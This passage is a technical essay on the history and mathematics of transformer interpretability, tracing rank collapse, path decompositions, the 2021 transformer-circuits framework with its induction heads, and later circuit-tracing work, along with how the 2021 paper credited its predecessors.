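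The proof has a hidden condition because it replaces eᵗ with 1 + 2t, which is an upper bound for positive t only up to about 1.256. Masumura and Taki (2025) state the condition when they adapt the proof in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*. The part of the scores that contains R twice must not differ by more than about 1.256 between any two tokens, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.5 in attention weight. The theorem therefore does not cover heads in which this part is much larger for one token than for the others.

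Masumura and Taki also measured the collapse in untrained attention-only networks on small images. The spread, relative to the size of the whole matrix, was 0.49 with one layer, 0.077 with two and 0.0008 with three, which roughly matches a cubic rate. From four layers on, it stayed near 0.0000018, probably because of limited numerical precision.

Another reason the theorem doesn't cover GPT-style models is that its proof requires every token to attend to every other, as Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*. They proved that collapse also happens when tokens can attend only to earlier ones, but their bound decays at an ordinary exponential rate. The path decomposition itself works for any attention pattern.

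### What prevents the collapse

Residual connections add a path that skips every layer and carries the differences between input tokens forward intact. Dong and colleagues conclude that residual connections are crucial, but they prove only that infinitely many settings of the weights preserve the spread at any depth. Their simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so attention contributes nothing. They left a tight lower bound as an open problem. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) gives a lower bound for networks with an adjustable multiplier on the residual connection, and shows that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions.

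MLPs have a weaker effect. They multiply c by λ, the largest factor by which an MLP can magnify the difference between two inputs. A larger λ slows the decay or takes the network outside the range where the theorem guarantees decay. But an MLP applies the same weights to each position separately, so it can't restore differences between tokens once they are identical.

Dong and colleagues also wrote that layer normalisation "plays no role". They mistakenly represented it as a multiplication on the right, which can't increase a matrix's rank. Layer normalisation divides each token's vector by its own standard deviation, which is a multiplication on the left. Wu and colleagues refuted the conclusion as well, by showing that attention with normalisation still collapses exponentially with some value matrices, but that with others the tokens can settle into a stable state of any rank from one to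 full.

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that normalisation leaves rank unchanged under mild conditions, and that adding attention's output to the stream almost always increases rank unless it is already full. These results are compatible with the others because they concern exact rank. Two rows that differ by a millionth still count as different, so a network can have full rank and be almost completely collapsed in the sense of the 2021 theorem.

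Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) later showed, in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, that collapse in an untrained network makes the gradients of the query and key matrices vanish, so those matrices barely learn. Scaling down what each layer adds, by an amount that depends on the network's depth, prevents this. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that a related collapse occurs within a single attention layer as the text gets longer, and that it speeds up the collapse with depth. In *Force without transmission* (2026), researchers collapsed small transformers by weakening their residual connections and then tried to repair them. They added two penalties on low rank to the training objective, but neither reversed the collapse.

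### Tests on trained models

Dong and colleagues ran 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies through BERT, Albert and XLNet, and measured the relative spread after each layer. When they removed the residual connections, the spread collapsed rapidly in all three models, before and after training. Keeping the MLPs did not seem to help, but they warn against relying on this result, because removing the residual connections gave the MLPs inputs very different from those in training.

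In a toy experiment, they trained a one-layer transformer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, then applied it repeatedly to its own output, which amounts to running a deep network without residual connections between its layers. With attention alone, the two points drifted together. Increasing the width from 32 to 128 made the drift hard to see. The theorem would suggest this, since wider models started with larger weights, as measured by β. Adding an MLP or a residual connection inside the repeated layer stopped the drift or slowed it drastically.

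They also tested what paths of different lengths contribute. They trained six-layer models with two or three heads per layer on three tasks: memorising random labels for 500 sentences, sorting eight letters, and deciding which of ten points lie on the outer boundary of the set. After ordinary training, they sampled paths of a given length and made predictions using only the sum of their outputs.

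Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% on the three tasks. Long paths did little better than guessing. The path that skips every layer was useless, probably because it contains no information about the other tokens. Dong and colleagues conclude that a transformer relies "almost exclusively on short paths" and behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks.

Testing long paths on their own is a poor way to measure what they add to short ones. A path that only corrects the errors of other paths would look useless by itself, even if removing it from the full model did a lot of damage. A short path also differs from a shallow network, because earlier layers can affect its output without being on the path. In the formula, a path through one head in layer 6 uses that head's attention pattern, which the model computed from a stream that five layers had already changed.

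Elhage and colleagues later used a test that avoids the first problem. They froze a two-layer model's attention patterns and found that adding paths through two heads to the shorter paths reduced the loss only slightly. They stress that the test doesn't measure how the first layer affects the second layer's patterns, because the frozen patterns already include that effect.

### The link to the 2016 work

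Dong and colleagues acknowledge the strong resemblance to Veit and colleagues' account of ResNets. In their section on related work, they write that the 2016 paper "introduced an analogous interpretation" of residual networks as paths of varying lengths. They separately say that researchers had already identified ensemble-like behaviour in ResNets, though without studying rank collapse. They do not say in either passage that the 2016 paper gave them the idea for the decomposition.

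The two papers also explain the importance of short paths differently. Veit and colleagues attribute it to long paths carrying little gradient during training, and Dong and colleagues to the output of a long path losing the differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues say this follows from their theorem, but the theorem covers networks without residual connections, where each layer computes its attention pattern from tokens that have already become more alike. With residual connections, the attention patterns on a long path are computed from a residual stream that still contains those differences, so the argument for a cubic rate no longer applies. Repeated averaging may still make the outputs of long paths uniform across tokens, but more slowly.

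Dong and colleagues wanted to establish what attention can and can't express and to improve the design of transformers, so they needed only the size of each path. They did not examine what any particular head in a trained model had learned. Their decomposition ends at the final token vectors, whereas the 2021 framework extends each path to the vocabulary scores. Elhage and colleagues describe their contribution as using this kind of mathematics to explain how models work.

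The citations therefore form a chain from the 2016 paper through Dong and colleagues to the 2021 framework. This makes Dong and colleagues the most likely indirect route for the ResNet idea, but the framework's citation of their paper is weak evidence of influence. Elhage and colleagues say that Dong and colleagues' paper derives "the same structure we find", which could describe either a source or a parallel discovery. The dates don't settle which it was, because the framework's statement of contributions says that it developed in conversations and experiments "over the last year", a period that began before March 2021 and continued after Dong and colleagues presented their work at a machine-learning conference in July.

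## How the 2021 framework put the pieces together

The sum over paths in *Attention is not all you need* ends at the final token vectors, whose entries have no obvious meaning. Elhage and colleagues extended each path back to an input token and forward to the vocabulary scores. Each path then becomes a table of how much one token raises or lowers the score of another. They also expanded the attention scores into paths, which gave them a way to explain why a head attends where it does.

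### One head as two matrices

Code usually computes a head's output at position i in three steps:

v_j = W_V x_j (a value for each position j)

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j (an average, weighted by the attention pattern A)

output_i = W_O r_i (an expansion to the full width of the stream)

Each A_ij is a single number, so it can move past the matrices, and the three steps become one:

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

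The layer's output is the sum of these vectors over its heads, because the large output matrix splits into one block per head.

The query and key matrices also matter only as a product. Apart from the usual scaling, the score that position i gives to position j is

score_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

W_QK therefore determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it moves from there. Queries, keys and values are intermediate results that can be left out of the equations, but running a model this way would be inefficient because the combined matrices are larger. In a model with a width of 768 and heads of size 64, W_OV has 589,824 entries, while W_O and W_V together have 98,304.

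### From tokens to logits in one layer

A transformer with no layers multiplies the current token's embedding by the unembedding matrix. The product W_U W_E is a table with one row and one column for each vocabulary entry. Because the prediction depends only on the current token, the model can at best learn how often one token follows another.

Adding one attention layer, without an MLP, gives

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

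Here t_j is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token at position j. Multiplying a table by t_j picks out that token's column. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the logits, without passing through a head. In larger models this path still seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", which general rules of grammar don't cover.

Each head h adds one more term, which contains the table W_U W_OV^h W_E, called the head's OV circuit. This table gives the effect of each source token on the score of each possible next token, if the head attends to that source. A second table, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, is the head's QK circuit. It gives the attention score for each pair of current and source tokens, ignoring position.

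Together, the two circuits describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. After "keep … in", for example, a head can attend back to "keep" and raise the score of "mind". Having two separate tables also causes mistakes. Suppose a head puts half of its attention on "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit would raise the scores of "mind" and "bay" by 2 each with full attention. The head then adds 1 to both words in both contexts, so it favours "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as much as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the tables of trained heads.

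Most heads in the one-layer models of "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" mainly copied, by raising the score of whichever token they attended to. The paper used the eigenvalues of each head's OV circuit to detect copying automatically. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted group of tokens raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying. The measure is imperfect, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores.

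The tables are exact, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000, each has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a giant linear regression, in which every step is clear but nobody can keep all the numbers in mind.

### Frozen attention

The equation for one layer is not linear in the tokens, despite its form, because the attention weights A^h_ij also depend on them. Elhage and colleagues deal with this through a thought experiment. They run the model once to record every attention pattern, then again with each head forced to use its recorded pattern, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

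Suppose a head gives "cat" a weight of 0.9, and the second run replaces "cat" with "dog" but keeps the weight fixed. The head's contribution to the logits changes by exactly 0.9 times the difference between the two tokens' columns in its OV circuit. In an ordinary run, the head might also attend less to "dog", and the frozen calculation would miss that change. Freezing therefore separates the question of what the model does given its attention patterns from the question of why it has those patterns.

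### Two layers of 12 heads

For two layers, with the patterns frozen, the model is a product of four factors:

logits = W_U (I + heads of layer 2)(I + heads of layer 1) W_E t

Multiplying it out gives 169 terms, of three types.

| Type of term | Number | Movement between positions | Table from tokens to logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 1 | None | W_U W_E |
| One head | 24 | A^h | W_U W_OV^h W_E |
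| Virtual head | 144 | A^h₂ A^h₁ | W_U W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁ W_E |

A virtual head is a pair of heads, one from each layer, in which the second moves information that the first has already moved. Its attention pattern and OV matrix are products of the two heads' patterns and matrices, so the pair works like an additional head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already move information from that position.

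The count matches the earlier formula, (H + 1)^L. Elhage and colleagues also mention treating the residual connection as an extra head, but keep the stream separate because it behaves differently from a head.

### Three ways for heads to combine

The virtual heads do not cover every interaction between the layers. A second-layer head reads the stream three times, through its query, key and value matrices, and a first-layer head can affect any of these readings:

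- In Q-composition, the earlier head changes the query, and so what the later head looks for.
- In K-composition, the earlier head changes the keys, and so which positions match.
- In V-composition, the earlier head changes the values, and so what the later head moves.

Only V-composition produces virtual heads. Q- and K-composition change the later head's attention pattern, which the expansion of the logits treats as fixed. To show their effects, Elhage and colleagues expanded the attention scores as well. The stream that enters layer 2 is the sum of 13 pieces, the embedding and the outputs of the 12 first-layer heads. A score multiplies a query-side vector by a key-side vector, so for each second-layer head it expands into 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One term uses only the embeddings, 12 involve a first-layer head only on the query side, 12 involve one only on the key side, and the other 144 involve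 one on each side.

This second expansion traces to particular heads a dependence between paths that Dong and colleagues had only acknowledged.

### Induction heads

The main discovery from the two-layer models was the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. In a text that contains "Ada Byron" and later reaches "Ada" again, it raises the score of "Byron" in four steps:

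1. In layer 1, a previous-token head at "Byron" attends to "Ada" and writes information about "Ada" into the stream at "Byron".
2. In layer 2, the induction head at the second "Ada" forms a query that looks for "Ada".
3. The key at "Byron" contains the information from step 1, so it matches the query, and the head attends to "Byron".
4. The head's OV circuit copies "Byron" to the logits.

Step 3 is K-composition. In the expansion of the logits, the whole process appears as a single term that runs from the token "Byron" through the induction head to the score of "Byron". The previous-token head is not in that term, so deleting it with the attention patterns frozen would leave the term unchanged. In a normal run, though, the induction head could not find "Byron" without it. Someone who looked only at the sum of value paths would wrongly conclude that the previous-token head played no part in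 the prediction.

One-layer models can copy too, but less selectively. At the token "R", their heads can attend back to " Ralph" and predict "alph", because those fragments often appear together in the training text. An induction head relies on an earlier occurrence of the current token in the same text instead of such statistics. Elhage and colleagues tested this by repeating a sequence of random tokens three times, and the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier repetition. When an induction head finds no earlier occurrence, it attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

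They also checked the weights for this mechanism. In an induction head, the K-composition term of the QK circuit should match a token with itself and the OV circuit should copy tokens, so both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. This was true of every induction head in the model. The test is partly circular, because the researchers had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition. But strong composition could just as easily have produced negative eigenvalues, so the signs are still evidence.

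### Measuring the virtual heads

Elhage and colleagues ignored the 144 virtual heads when explaining the model because none looked important. Many small terms could still matter together, so they devised a test that adds paths in order of length.

They first run the model and save its attention patterns, which they keep fixed on all later runs. On the second run, they save each head's output but add zeros to the stream in its place. On each run after that, they save the new outputs but add the ones saved on the previous run. The table shows this procedure for the earlier two-token model with one head in each layer. The model's four paths contribute 2, 1, 1.5 and 0.75 at the second token.

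| Run with frozen patterns | Added by first head | Added by second head | Result | Paths included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 2 | Direct path |
| Second | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Also those through one head |
| Third | 1 | 2.25 | 5.25 | Also the one through both heads |

On the second run, the second head receives 3 instead of 2, so its saved output rises from 1.5 to 2.25, and the third run uses that value. The method takes one run for each path length, however many heads the model has, plus the initial run that records the patterns.

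In the trained two-layer model, adding the virtual heads reduced the prediction loss only slightly. Among the single-head terms, those in the second layer mattered most. That layer contains the induction heads, whose recorded attention patterns already include the effect of the previous-token head. The result therefore shows that V-composition is not important in this model, but it does not measure the importance of K-composition.

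Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads might matter more in larger models, since the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers. A virtual head could also handle small tasks that don't warrant a whole head, such as passing on the tense of an earlier verb.

### The corrected diagram

The original article included a diagram of how strongly each pair of heads composed. For K-composition, the measure was

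‖W_QK^h₂ W_OV^h₁‖ / (‖W_QK^h₂‖ ‖W_OV^h₁‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices. The diagram showed substantial composition between only one first-layer head, the previous-token head, and some of the second-layer heads.

Chris Olah, one of the authors, later explained in a correction that the diagram was wrong. To save computation, their software had reordered the matrices in each product. This is safe for some quantities, such as the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, but not for the Frobenius norm. For example, if A's only nonzero entry is a 1 in its top right corner and B's is a 1 in its top left corner, AB contains only zeros but BA contains a 1.

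The faulty calculation accidentally measured how much a later head built its query from the same subspace that an earlier head wrote to. Induction heads do this with the previous-token head, so the diagram highlighted that link and hid others. The corrected diagram shows more composition, including two induction heads that also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The link to the previous-token head is as strong as before, and the ablation of the virtual heads is still valid because the error affected only the diagram.

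### Why study the parts

The logit lens decodes the stream as a whole. Elhage and colleagues decided that the stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study", because it is a sum of contributions from many heads and neurons. If the sum is linear, one can multiply out the weights and see how each contribution reaches the logits.

Their other reason is that the stream is crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLPs have already written to the stream, each with four neurons per stream dimension. The stream therefore carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions, and the remaining layers have just as many neurons that will read from it. A single stream vector may contain messages between many pairs of layers at once. Virtual weights, the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix, separate these messages by showing which parts of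 the earlier layer's output the later layer can read.

Rotating the stream also leaves virtual weights unchanged, so they don't depend on what its individual entries mean. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* confirms that information in trained models tends to line up with individual entries, which makes them less arbitrary than the architecture suggests. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, and rules out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes. This finding doesn't affect the argument for virtual weights.

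Independent work supports the idea of the stream as a communication channel. Pavlick and her co-authors (2024) analysed a mechanism that two language models use to suppress certain items in a text. They found that earlier layers write to small subspaces of the stream and later layers read from them. In GPT-2, moving a vector through one three-dimensional subspace changed which list item it pointed to, so the channels were narrow enough to isolate, at least for this mechanism.

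### What changed from the earlier work

The table compares the 2021 framework with its closest precursors.

| Earlier work | What it examined | What the 2021 framework examined |
|---|---|---|
| Veit and colleagues | Paths through nonlinear image-processing blocks, which they counted and deleted | Paths that are exact tables from tokens to logits once attention is frozen |
| Abnar and Zuidema | Attention averaged over heads, with every head copying its input unchanged | Each head separately, with the weights that determine what it moves |
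| Kobayashi and colleagues | The length of the vector that a head moves | The whole vector, and which words it promotes |
| nostalgebraist | The running total, decoded after each block | Each component's contribution, decoded separately |
| Geva and colleagues | The words promoted by feed-forward neurons and layers | The words promoted by attention heads, traced back to source tokens |
| Dong and colleagues | The combined size of paths that end at token vectors | The content of individual paths, and the paths that form the attention scores |

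Geva and colleagues had decoded single components a year earlier by applying the unembedding to feed-forward outputs. Decoding a feed-forward value shows which words a neuron promotes, but annotators had to read examples to find what activates it. The 2021 tables pair input words with output words, and in a one-layer attention-only model the QK and OV circuits give both from the weights alone.

### Where the expansion stops

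Most of these results depend on leaving out the MLPs. In a one-layer model with an MLP, the expansion still works as far as a neuron's input:

input to neurons = W_I W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_I W_OV^h W_E) t_j

The formula is the same as the one for the logits, with W_I, the neurons' input weights, in place of the unembedding. It shows which tokens excite each neuron, directly or through each head. The neuron then applies GELU, a smooth nonlinear function similar to ReLU, so the path can't continue as a matrix product. A new linear path leads from the neuron to the logits.

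In a deeper model, later neurons also read from earlier ones, so following a path requires knowing what each neuron along it represents. Elhage and colleagues had little success working this out, except for neurons about 5% of the way through the network, many of which responded to short phrases with similar meanings. A third of a standard transformer's parameters lie outside the MLPs, but the researchers estimate that attention-only analysis can explain less than that third, because many heads interact with MLPs.

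Layer normalisation causes a milder problem, because it divides every path that passes through it by a number that depends on the input. A path through two heads is scaled by different factors than a path through one, so a larger entry in a virtual head's table does not necessarily mean a larger effect.

### Additive but not linear

Computer scientist John Hewitt raises a more basic objection in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. The 2021 paper attributes a "deeply linear structure" to the stream, and researchers often cite this to justify the logit lens or steering, which adds a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour. Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be a linear function of.

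The final vector in the residual stream is linear in the layers' outputs because it is their sum, but each later layer's output depends on the earlier ones. If someone adds a vector v to the stream in the middle of a model, every later layer receives a different input and computes a different output, so the final vector does not change by just v or by any simple function of v.

The two-dimensional transformer from the first worked example shows this. The stream is (2, 2) before the transformer's last neuron, and the final vector is (1, 3). Adding (0, 2) before the neuron doubles the neuron's activation and makes the final vector (0, 6), a change of (−1, 3). If the effect were linear, adding (0, −4) instead would change the final vector by (2, −6). The actual change is (1, −5), because the neuron switches off.

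Hewitt adds that a network doesn't need residual connections to be linear in this sense. Without them, the final state is still a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 for the last layer and 0 for the rest, so every network would count as deeply linear, not only transformers.

This argument shows that "linear" is the wrong word for what is special about the stream, but the weights still matter. An early layer has no direct path to the output if the weight is 0, but if the weight is 1, we can measure the layer's contribution to the logits, apart from the final normalisation. We can therefore still decompose the final logits into components (claim 4). This doesn't imply that an early contribution would keep the same effect if one changed it, or that the logit lens must work in middle layers.

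Hewitt also denies that layers read and write linearly. A layer that begins with a matrix multiplication can still compute a complicated function of the stream. His formula also puts normalisation at the end of the MLP, so even its neurons' contributions don't add up linearly. This objection to linear writing doesn't apply to the models in the 2021 paper, which normalise only when a layer reads the stream.

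The strongest results in the 2021 paper concern attention-only models with frozen attention patterns. In these models, adding v changes the final vector by a fixed linear function of v, apart from normalisation. The objection is stronger against later uses of "linear" for complete models. Hewitt accepts that steering and similar methods often work, perhaps because residual connections make additive solutions easy to learn. He argues that researchers should judge these methods by their results, not by appeal to the architecture.

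### Circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the frozen-attention method to complete language models. They replaced each MLP with features from a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP's output. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they froze the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation, and added back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

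The input to each feature is then a linear function of the activity of earlier features. Leaving aside the sum over the layers that a feature writes to, the effect of feature s on feature t is

effect = a_s × d_sᵀ J e_t

where a_s is the activity of s, d_s is the vector it writes and e_t is the vector that t reads. J is a sum over all the paths between them. Each step of a path either stays in the residual stream, which changes nothing, or passes through a head, which multiplies by an attention weight and an OV matrix. This is the 2021 path expansion with features at the ends in place of tokens and logits.

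Ameisen and colleagues credit the 2021 paper with exploring frozen attention in depth, and say that its discussion of MLPs contains essentially the approach they use. Chris Olah is an author of both papers.

The method was applied to an 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph of effects shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to the answer.

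With the added error terms, the replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly on the chosen prompt, but it may do so by a different mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in the original model, the replacement predicted the effects reasonably well a few layers later but much worse after many layers.

Freezing also left the graph unable to explain why the model attends to particular tokens, a problem the 2021 paper had addressed by expanding the attention scores. For example, when Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this might be seen as "a kind of regression", because earlier methods could explain the same behaviour in a two-layer model.

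Researchers have since carried the method to other models, with the same restriction. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators, where each graph explains one feature at one generation step. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also treats attention and normalisation as constants. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that freezing them makes the direct effects exact but leaves out each feature's influence on the attention patterns.

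### Restoring the attention scores

Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of attention scores, which the earlier paper lacked. It splits the residual stream at the query and key positions into features, then expands the attention score into one term for each pair of query and key features. The 2021 framework expanded the scores in the same way, but with heads instead of features.

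They also wanted to know which heads carried each effect, but there were too many paths to trace. With 12 heads per layer, information can take 13⁴ = 28,561 paths through four layers of attention, since at each layer it can pass through any one head or skip them all. To avoid this, they used sparse autoencoders to split the stream into features at every layer, so that no effect passes through more than one head before reaching another feature. The drawback is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear. They also went back to studying the stream itself, though one feature at a time, after the 2021 paper had avoided this because the stream was too crowded to study directly.

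For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attended from the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it, and a feature at "Sally" representing the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the most relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The mechanism resembles the one in the two-layer model, except that it matches meanings as well as exact words.

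The expansion explains a head's score for each position, but attention also depends on how that score compares with the others. A head may attend to a word mainly because something lowered the scores of the other words, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such cases by hand.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found another case of K-composition in Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head seems to attend from a place to others that don't match it. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. A token-to-token table would have shown only a puzzling link between "Ivory" and "a", so such tables can mislead, even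 when the tokens are readable, once earlier layers have moved information between positions.

Another approach makes attention easier to interpret. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, the OpenMOSS group has built "complete replacement models" that use sparse, interpretable units in place of both attention and MLPs. The site can draw the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

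### Reading virtual weights directly

Each of these graphs describes one prompt, whereas the 2021 paper's tables apply to every input. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) extended such tables to a model with an MLP. They trained a one-layer transformer with four heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalisation, and replaced its MLP with transcoder features. Writing out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million.

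Many of these weights turned out to be useless or harmful. For example, in the last step of completing "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model must predict "E" after "IN". Decoded separately, the direct path, attention and the MLP each gave their highest score to a different wrong token, but "E" won because all three scored it fairly high. The largest direct weight from "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues attribute such weights to interference, in which a useful connection between one pair of tokens can create an accidental one between another pair because the stream has only 256 dimensions.

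They then estimated how much each weight affected the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Choosing which weights to remove by size raised the loss much more, so the largest entries in a table are an unreliable guide to what the model uses. Even so, nearly half of the weights they sampled helped on average, which would leave well over 100 million useful weights in a one-layer model.

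## What the 2021 paper credited, rederived and left out

In their introduction, Elhage and colleagues describe their approach as "conceptualizing the operation of transformers in a new but mathematically equivalent way". They are more modest in their related-work section, where they write that most of their mathematical observations "aren't in themselves novel" and that their contribution is "leveraging this type of thinking to mechanistic interpretability of models". The two passages are consistent if "new" refers to using the mathematics to explain what particular models have learned. Elhage and colleagues add that even where they know of no earlier paper, they assume some researchers who work closely with transformers already knew the result. They name nobody in this broad concession, so their individual acknowledgements are better evidence of what they owed to whom.

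### The Distill Circuits thread

The 2021 paper draws most clearly on the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill that tried to reverse engineer the image classifier InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues say they want to do something similar for large language models. Chris Olah worked on both projects, and the paper's statement of contributions credits him with developing the framework's foundational ideas and leading the work.

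The thread provided the goal and a way of working with weights, but none of the five claims. A single weight is hard to interpret without knowing what it connects. Voss and colleagues had discussed this problem in one of the thread's articles, and Elhage and colleagues cite that discussion when they multiply matrices together until both ends of a path are tokens.

They also looked for a replacement for the convolution, which had made the image classifier's weights easier to read. A convolution uses the same weights at every location, so researchers can lay out the weights between two neurons as a small grid of relative positions. In the thread's example, the grid shows at a glance that one curve detector excites another along the tangent of the curve. Someone faced with 25 separate weights would have trouble seeing this. In a transformer, the path expansion gives virtual weights of the form

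y_i = W₀ x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_h x_j

Here W₀ is the weight of the direct path, and each head h has its own weight W_h, whereas a convolution has a weight for each relative position. If every head attends to a fixed relative position, this is exactly a convolution. For example, y_i = 2x_i + 3x_{i−1} is a direct path with weight 2 plus a previous-token head with weight 3. A head that attends to the previous verb has no fixed offset, so in that case the match is only an analogy. Elhage and colleagues credit Cordonnier and colleagues with exploring the exact equivalence in depth. Cordonnier also co-wrote *Attention is not all you need*, so by December 2021 the Anthropic team knew of two of his papers on the algebra of attention.

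Other parts of the thread's method did not carry over. Attention heads have no close counterpart in an image network. Attention scores are also bilinear, so doubling the query-side vector doubles the score, and doubling the vectors on both sides quadruples it. Goh and colleagues had touched on such interactions in a model that combines images and text. And because the individual entries of the residual stream need not mean anything, researchers can't study them one by one as they would neurons. Elhage and colleagues say that they lost some methods this way but gained another, since the stream is linear and they can expand the model's computation into paths through it. This suggests that they turned to paths partly because the stream had no neurons to study.

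### Mathematics in other papers

The logit lens has its own heading in the related-work section. Elhage and colleagues write that their approach "could be seen as making a similar observation", then move from the whole stream to its parts. They say that pushing the linear structure as far back into the model as possible leads roughly to their method. This is a logical route from nostalgebraist's post to the framework, but "could be seen as" doesn't mean that they took it.

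Besides Dong and colleagues, whose path decomposition they single out, they name Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, who with other researchers had written multi-head attention as a "multi-way einsum". This notation expresses a whole computation as one sum over labelled indices. For an attention layer, it looks something like this:

output_id = Σ_h Σ_j Σ_c Σ_k A^h_ij x_jc V^h_ck O^h_kd

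The letters i and j label positions, c and d label entries of the stream, and k labels entries of a head's value vector. The sums can be done in any order. Summing over k first gives the algebra of claim 5, in which V and O merge into one matrix that handles content while the attention pattern handles positions. Elhage and colleagues say only that the einsum description "might be seen as" another expression of the structure they highlight, so they seem to have noticed the similarity afterwards.

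Some credits appear only in footnotes. One, on the Schmidhuber group, concerns the architecture that transformers inherited. In another, the paper notes that the zero-layer model parallels a 2014 observation by Levy and Goldberg. They found that many word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language systems learned for each word, amount to a factorisation of a table of log-likelihoods. In the zero-layer transformer, the product W_U W_E likewise uses two much smaller matrices to approximate a table of how likely each token is to follow another. Another footnote gives the "skip-gram" of Mikolov and colleagues as the inspiration for the name "skip-trigram". The team therefore knew some of the older research on language processing and credited it even for small points.

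### Research on attention heads

On attention heads, Elhage and colleagues say that their work "follows the lead of several previous papers". They trace this research to visualisations by Llion Jones, another co-author of the original transformer paper, and mention later studies that matched individual heads to grammatical relations. They consider the largest difference to be their goal of explaining a model's computation from end to end, whereas the earlier studies described attention patterns. They also point out that they studied only very small models that predict the next token, instead of filling gaps as BERT does.

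The 2021 paper credits Kobayashi and colleagues with a way of displaying attention. It includes "value-weighted" attention patterns, which multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the position it points to. Elhage and colleagues write that Kobayashi and colleagues had "also recently introduced" this approach, and the "also" suggests that Elhage and colleagues arrived at it independently. The two measures differ slightly because Kobayashi and colleagues took the length after applying the head's output matrix, while the 2021 paper takes it before. A long value vector that the output matrix shrinks almost to nothing would therefore look important in the 2021 display but not in Kobayashi and colleagues' version.

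Elhage and colleagues cite the dispute over attention as explanation and offer their framework as a way to classify how attention weights can mislead in attention-only models. A head that acts alone is easy to interpret, because its weights show which tokens it moved information from and its OV circuit shows the effect on the logits. The weights can mislead when heads combine through their queries, keys or values.

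*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* also warns about methods that use gradients to measure a token's importance. Suppose an induction head has found "Ada Byron" earlier in the text and puts 99% of its attention on "Byron". The head found "Byron" because the token before it was "Ada". But the slope of a softmax weight p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A small change to the key would therefore barely move the attention weight, and a gradient method would give "Ada" very little credit for a match that depends on it. This argument, which relies on K-composition, adds to a debate that language-processing researchers had begun.

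### Who is missing from the prose

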